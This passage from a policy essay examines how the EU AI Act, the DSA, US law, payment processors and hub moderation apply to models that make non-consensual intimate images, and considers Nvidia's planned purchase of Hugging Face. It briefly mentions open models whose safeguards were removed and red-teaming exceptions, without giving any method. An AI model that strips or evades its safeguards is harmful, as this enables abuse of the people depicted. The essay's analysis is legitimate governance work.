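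The regulation's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or reduce it enough. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them, at least those that need no significant technical changes. A licence clause restricting use would hardly pass this test by itself, though it could be enough for a truthful "yes" on the NeurIPS checklist.

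A system intended for intimate images of real people needs a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A website could build that into its service, but it is much harder to see how someone could do it for a file that anyone can download and run at home.

For intimate images, the ban does not cover cartoons, pictures of unidentifiable people, or edits that don't expose more of the body. The part on child abuse material takes its definition from an older EU directive and allows red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) where national law provides a defence. A hub would need that exception to test its own demos.

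The rule also covers people who use a system to make the banned material, but the AI Act's definition of a "deployer", its term for a user, excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who alters a classmate's photograph at home to make them appear nude would normally be prosecuted under criminal law instead.

### Who enforces the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% figure applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

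National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany, this is the job of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which received more than 40 new positions for its AI duties, according to Köver. The Commission's AI Office coordinates and is solely responsible for some cases, such as a chatbot made by the company that developed its underlying general-purpose model. A typical demo on Hugging Face, which one person builds on somebody else's model, would usually fall to a national authority.

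Those authorities can't inspect everything. Hugging Face hosts a million applications, according to Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167,000 hours, or two and a half years for 40 people working full time. The authorities will have to rely on complaints, outside audits and whatever the hub does itself.

Regulators will also struggle to find some of the people responsible. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, had warned that holding developers of open models liable for every later misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver explains that the new rules take account of this by treating a deliberately modified open model, such as one with its safeguards removed, as a new system for which the person who modified it is liable. This seems fair to the original developer, but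 the person who made the change may be known only by a username. A fine of €35 million has little effect on someone nobody can identify, so a regulator would have good reason to turn to the hub.

### Whether Hugging Face is covered

The ban's text names providers and deployers but not hosts. Hugging Face would be the provider of a system it developed and released under its own name, but most of what it hosts is other people's work.

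The difference between demos and files probably matters here too. Under the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A demo that edits pictures in a browser clearly has an interface, but a bare file of weights may not count as a system. Still, the regulation's preamble mentions open-source releases, so lawmakers seem to have expected the ban to reach some of them. The Next Web reported in July that the ban would miss the point because the tools were on Hugging Face and didn't need to be apps. That seems wrong about demos, since the final text covers AI systems of any form, but it may be right about many files.

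EU law is more likely to reach Hugging Face through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. A company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it finds out and fails to act quickly. It must give people a way to report such material, though it has no general duty to search for it. Since some undressing demos are now illegal in the EU, a precise enough complaint about one of these would oblige Hugging Face to act or risk liability.

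The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after warning them. If Hugging Face suspended people who repeatedly upload undressing demos, they would lose their followers and other models, a much bigger loss than one deleted page. But "manifestly" is a strict standard, and an image editor with a weak filter might not meet it.

A regulator could go further and argue that Hugging Face does more than store what users upload. EU courts have withheld the protection from services that play an active role in promoting what their users offer. Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that Hugging Face helps people compare and optimise tools that make non-consensual images. But most platforms rank and recommend content automatically, and if a court treated every ranking as an active role, few of them would be protected.

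Only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest DSA duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to society and paying for independent audits. Huang says Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably below the threshold, although the DSA also counts visitors without accounts.

Soon after the audit, Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the matter to the Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 30 July that the Commission was examining the findings and had pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced formal proceedings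 against Hugging Face. The ban is only days old, so it isn't yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret it.

### American law and the senator's letter

The US has a narrower rule. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform duties.

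The Act covers images but not the tools that make them. If somebody put a fake nude in the gallery on a model's page, Hugging Face would probably have to take the image down within two days. It could leave the model online, and another user could use it to make a new image the same day. The rule is easy to apply because the victim can identify the image, but the victim has to find it first.

In a letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what review an image-editing demo went through before it became public, how many demos the company had found that could make non-consensual images, and how many it had removed. Hugging Face had reportedly told WIRED that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had tried either, and what exactly had prevented it. Bouchaud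 and Faddoul's automated test suggests that she was right to ask.

The letter cites an article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that companies controlling access to generative AI should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity. This resembles the DSA's approach and is much less demanding for a hub than a duty to foresee every misuse.

Hassan asked for answers by 20 August. Neither the senator nor Hugging Face seems to have published a reply. Hassan is the committee's senior member from the minority party and can't force a company to answer a letter, so *t* × *D* was low from the start. Ignoring the letter would mainly bring bad publicity, which the audit had already caused.

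### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment companies brought about a bigger change at Civitai, though no law required it. 404 Media reported that Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 because of pressure from payment processors, which handle card payments for websites. A site that loses its processor may be unable to charge most of its customers.

Suppose a hub earns 100 a month, 90 of it through card payments, and would lose 10 by removing models of real people (invented figures). If it sees even a 20% chance of losing its card processor over those models, the expected loss from keeping them is 18, so removing them is cheaper. The processor can judge the site as a whole and leave its staff to find the offending models, which avoids much of the detection problem that weakens other threats.

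This is an uncomfortable way to make safety rules because a processor mostly wants to limit its own legal and reputational risk. It has little reason to object if a rule also removes harmless fan art. It may care a great deal about sexual images and hardly at all about a model that writes malware, which is less likely to embarrass it. People whose models disappear also have nobody to appeal to at the processor that made the demand, because they are the hub's customers.

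Payment pressure also works only on venues that need to take payments. After the ban, users re-uploaded thousands of the models to Hugging Face, whose income depends much less on people who make celebrity images. An archive that mostly publishes links may not need a card processor. arXiv and the conferences need money, but a card company has no obvious interest in what their papers contain.

### Singing presidents

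404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face had taken down several such models, including the one described earlier, while continuing to host ones that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, then the US president. A Hugging Face co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited the licence terms mentioned earlier and the company's ban on impersonation without consent. That ban seems to apply equally to the Biden models.

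Hugging Face had a possible motive to please Beijing. Weeks earlier, it had confirmed that the Chinese government had blocked its site, and called the block "regrettable". But this doesn't show that anyone in the Chinese government asked for the removals. A hub that acts mainly on complaints would also remove the Xi models and leave the Biden ones up if people reported only the Xi models.

If that explanation is right, Hugging Face was not acting for a government, but a government or a few of its supporters could still get satire removed by reporting it more often than anyone reports satire of other leaders. The rule they would use, a ban on impersonation without consent, is sensible because it protects ordinary people from fake nudes and cloned voices. But it needs an exception for political satire, or at least a public record of removals so that outsiders can compare how a hub treats different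 leaders.

The EU avoided most of this problem by drafting its ban narrowly. The ban covers intimate and sexually explicit material, so it does not apply to a song by a fake president.

### A gate run by the state

Governments can also check models themselves instead of pressing a venue to do it. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

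For the companies it covers, this gate is far stronger than any conference or hub. Only a few developers make such models, the check comes before public release, and an American company can't easily move to another government's jurisdiction. The gate has much less effect on a Chinese developer that uploads weights to a hub, or on someone who later modifies them.

The framework is also harder to examine from outside than Hugging Face's content policy, which is vague in places but public. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

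### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the AI industry, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will also own the main site where that industry publishes open models.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and keep working with other companies' chips and cloud services. Nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it. These pledges address the obvious commercial concern but barely cover moderation, apart from a line about Nvidia helping to improve safety and model evaluation. Huang did not explain who would decide which models to remove, or whether Nvidia's managers could overrule Hugging Face's staff.

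Nvidia would be judging uploads in which it has an interest. It has put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the hub, and Huang calls it the largest contributor of open models and data there. Many other contributors are its customers, and some compete with it. More downloads of large open models also probably mean more demand for chips, so a rule that made popular models harder to get could reduce Nvidia's sales as well as Hugging Face's traffic.

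A rich owner could also make the hub safer. Nvidia can easily afford more moderators and better testing, and it would have more to lose. If EU regulators based a fine on the parent company's turnover, as they can in competition cases, the maximum fine would be billions of euros instead of tens of millions. That would greatly raise *D*, but only for breaches that the law attributes to Hugging Face itself.

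The US Justice Department is asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report described in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department declined to comment. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

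The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports that the department has also looked at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open as well. How it has treated competitors' customers since then would be better evidence than either promise. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and it may not lead to a lawsuit.

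### What concentration does to a refusal

Competition lawyers worry about one company controlling distribution, but people who want a strong safety gate may hope for it. The invented author from the first section gains 1 by breaching a norm and loses 10 if refused with nowhere else to go. If a rival hub offers an outside option worth 8, the loss from refusal falls to 2, and the hub has to catch 50% of breaches to deter the author. If the rival closes and the next-best option is worth only 2, the loss is 8, and catching 12.5% is enough.

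But the same change quadruples what a developer loses when the hub wrongly turns them away, from 2 (10 − 8) to 8 (10 − 2). *L* − *O* measures the hub's power over both people who break its rules and people its owner happens to dislike, so concentration can't increase one without increasing the other.

When one hub dominates, norms are easier to enforce because uploaders it refuses can't take their audience elsewhere. But the hub also has less reason to enforce them, because it can ignore complaints from users who have nowhere better to go. Without a law or some other outside threat, it might enforce very little.

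Competition authorities could make this easier or harder. If the Justice Department allowed the deal on condition that Hugging Face treat all developers equally, a carelessly worded condition could let an uploader challenge every removal as discrimination. A better one would allow removals under published rules and require the hub to apply the same rules to Nvidia's own models.

### Rules, reasons, appeals and counts

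People who lose a paper or a model to a refusal may accept it more readily if they could have known the rule, can find out why they broke it, and can ask somebody else to look again. Everyone else needs figures on refusals to judge whether the venue is consistent. Venues now provide these things very unevenly:

| Venue | Published rules | Reasons given | Second look | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
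| NeurIPS, on ethics | Yes, but it doesn't define a gross violation | Ethics reviews and guidance to authors | Authors can reply, and some may resubmit | Flagged papers for 2020 to 2023 |
| arXiv | Yes, but the list of grounds is open-ended | No detailed explanation | By other moderators | No apparent count of bans |
| Hugging Face | Yes, with wide discretion | Sometimes, in a public discussion | By the company or a certified outside body | Hassan asked for them in July |

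Hugging Face looks better than arXiv on appeals, probably because the law requires it to offer them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes someone's content must normally tell them why, offer an internal complaint procedure and let them go to a certified dispute settlement body. It must also publish regular reports on its moderation and send its reasons to a public database, though small companies are exempt from some of these duties. The settlement body can't impose a binding decision, so a developer who wins there might still have to persuade the hub or go to court.

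The formal procedure also depends on the hub making consistent decisions. After Transformer sent Hugging Face its list of celebrity models, the company removed only some of them, and readers could not tell which rule it had applied. Appeals by uploaders whose models were removed do little for an actress depicted by a model that is still up, unless people who report content can also challenge a decision to do nothing. The DSA gives them that right too, and a hub could extend it to complaints from outside the EU.

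If Nvidia completes its purchase, someone it doesn't employ should handle complaints about its own models and its competitors'. For a hobbyist's model, an ordinary internal appeal would usually be enough. It would also help if Hugging Face separately counted removals that followed a government request and named the country. It could then cite that count when asked about another case like the singing president.

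arXiv and the conferences could copy the cheaper parts without waiting for a regulator. A sentence of explanation for each refusal would take a moderator perhaps another minute, which is a lot when the usual check takes one minute, but arXiv could limit it to bans and rejected appeals. It could publish the number of people it has banned without naming any of them.
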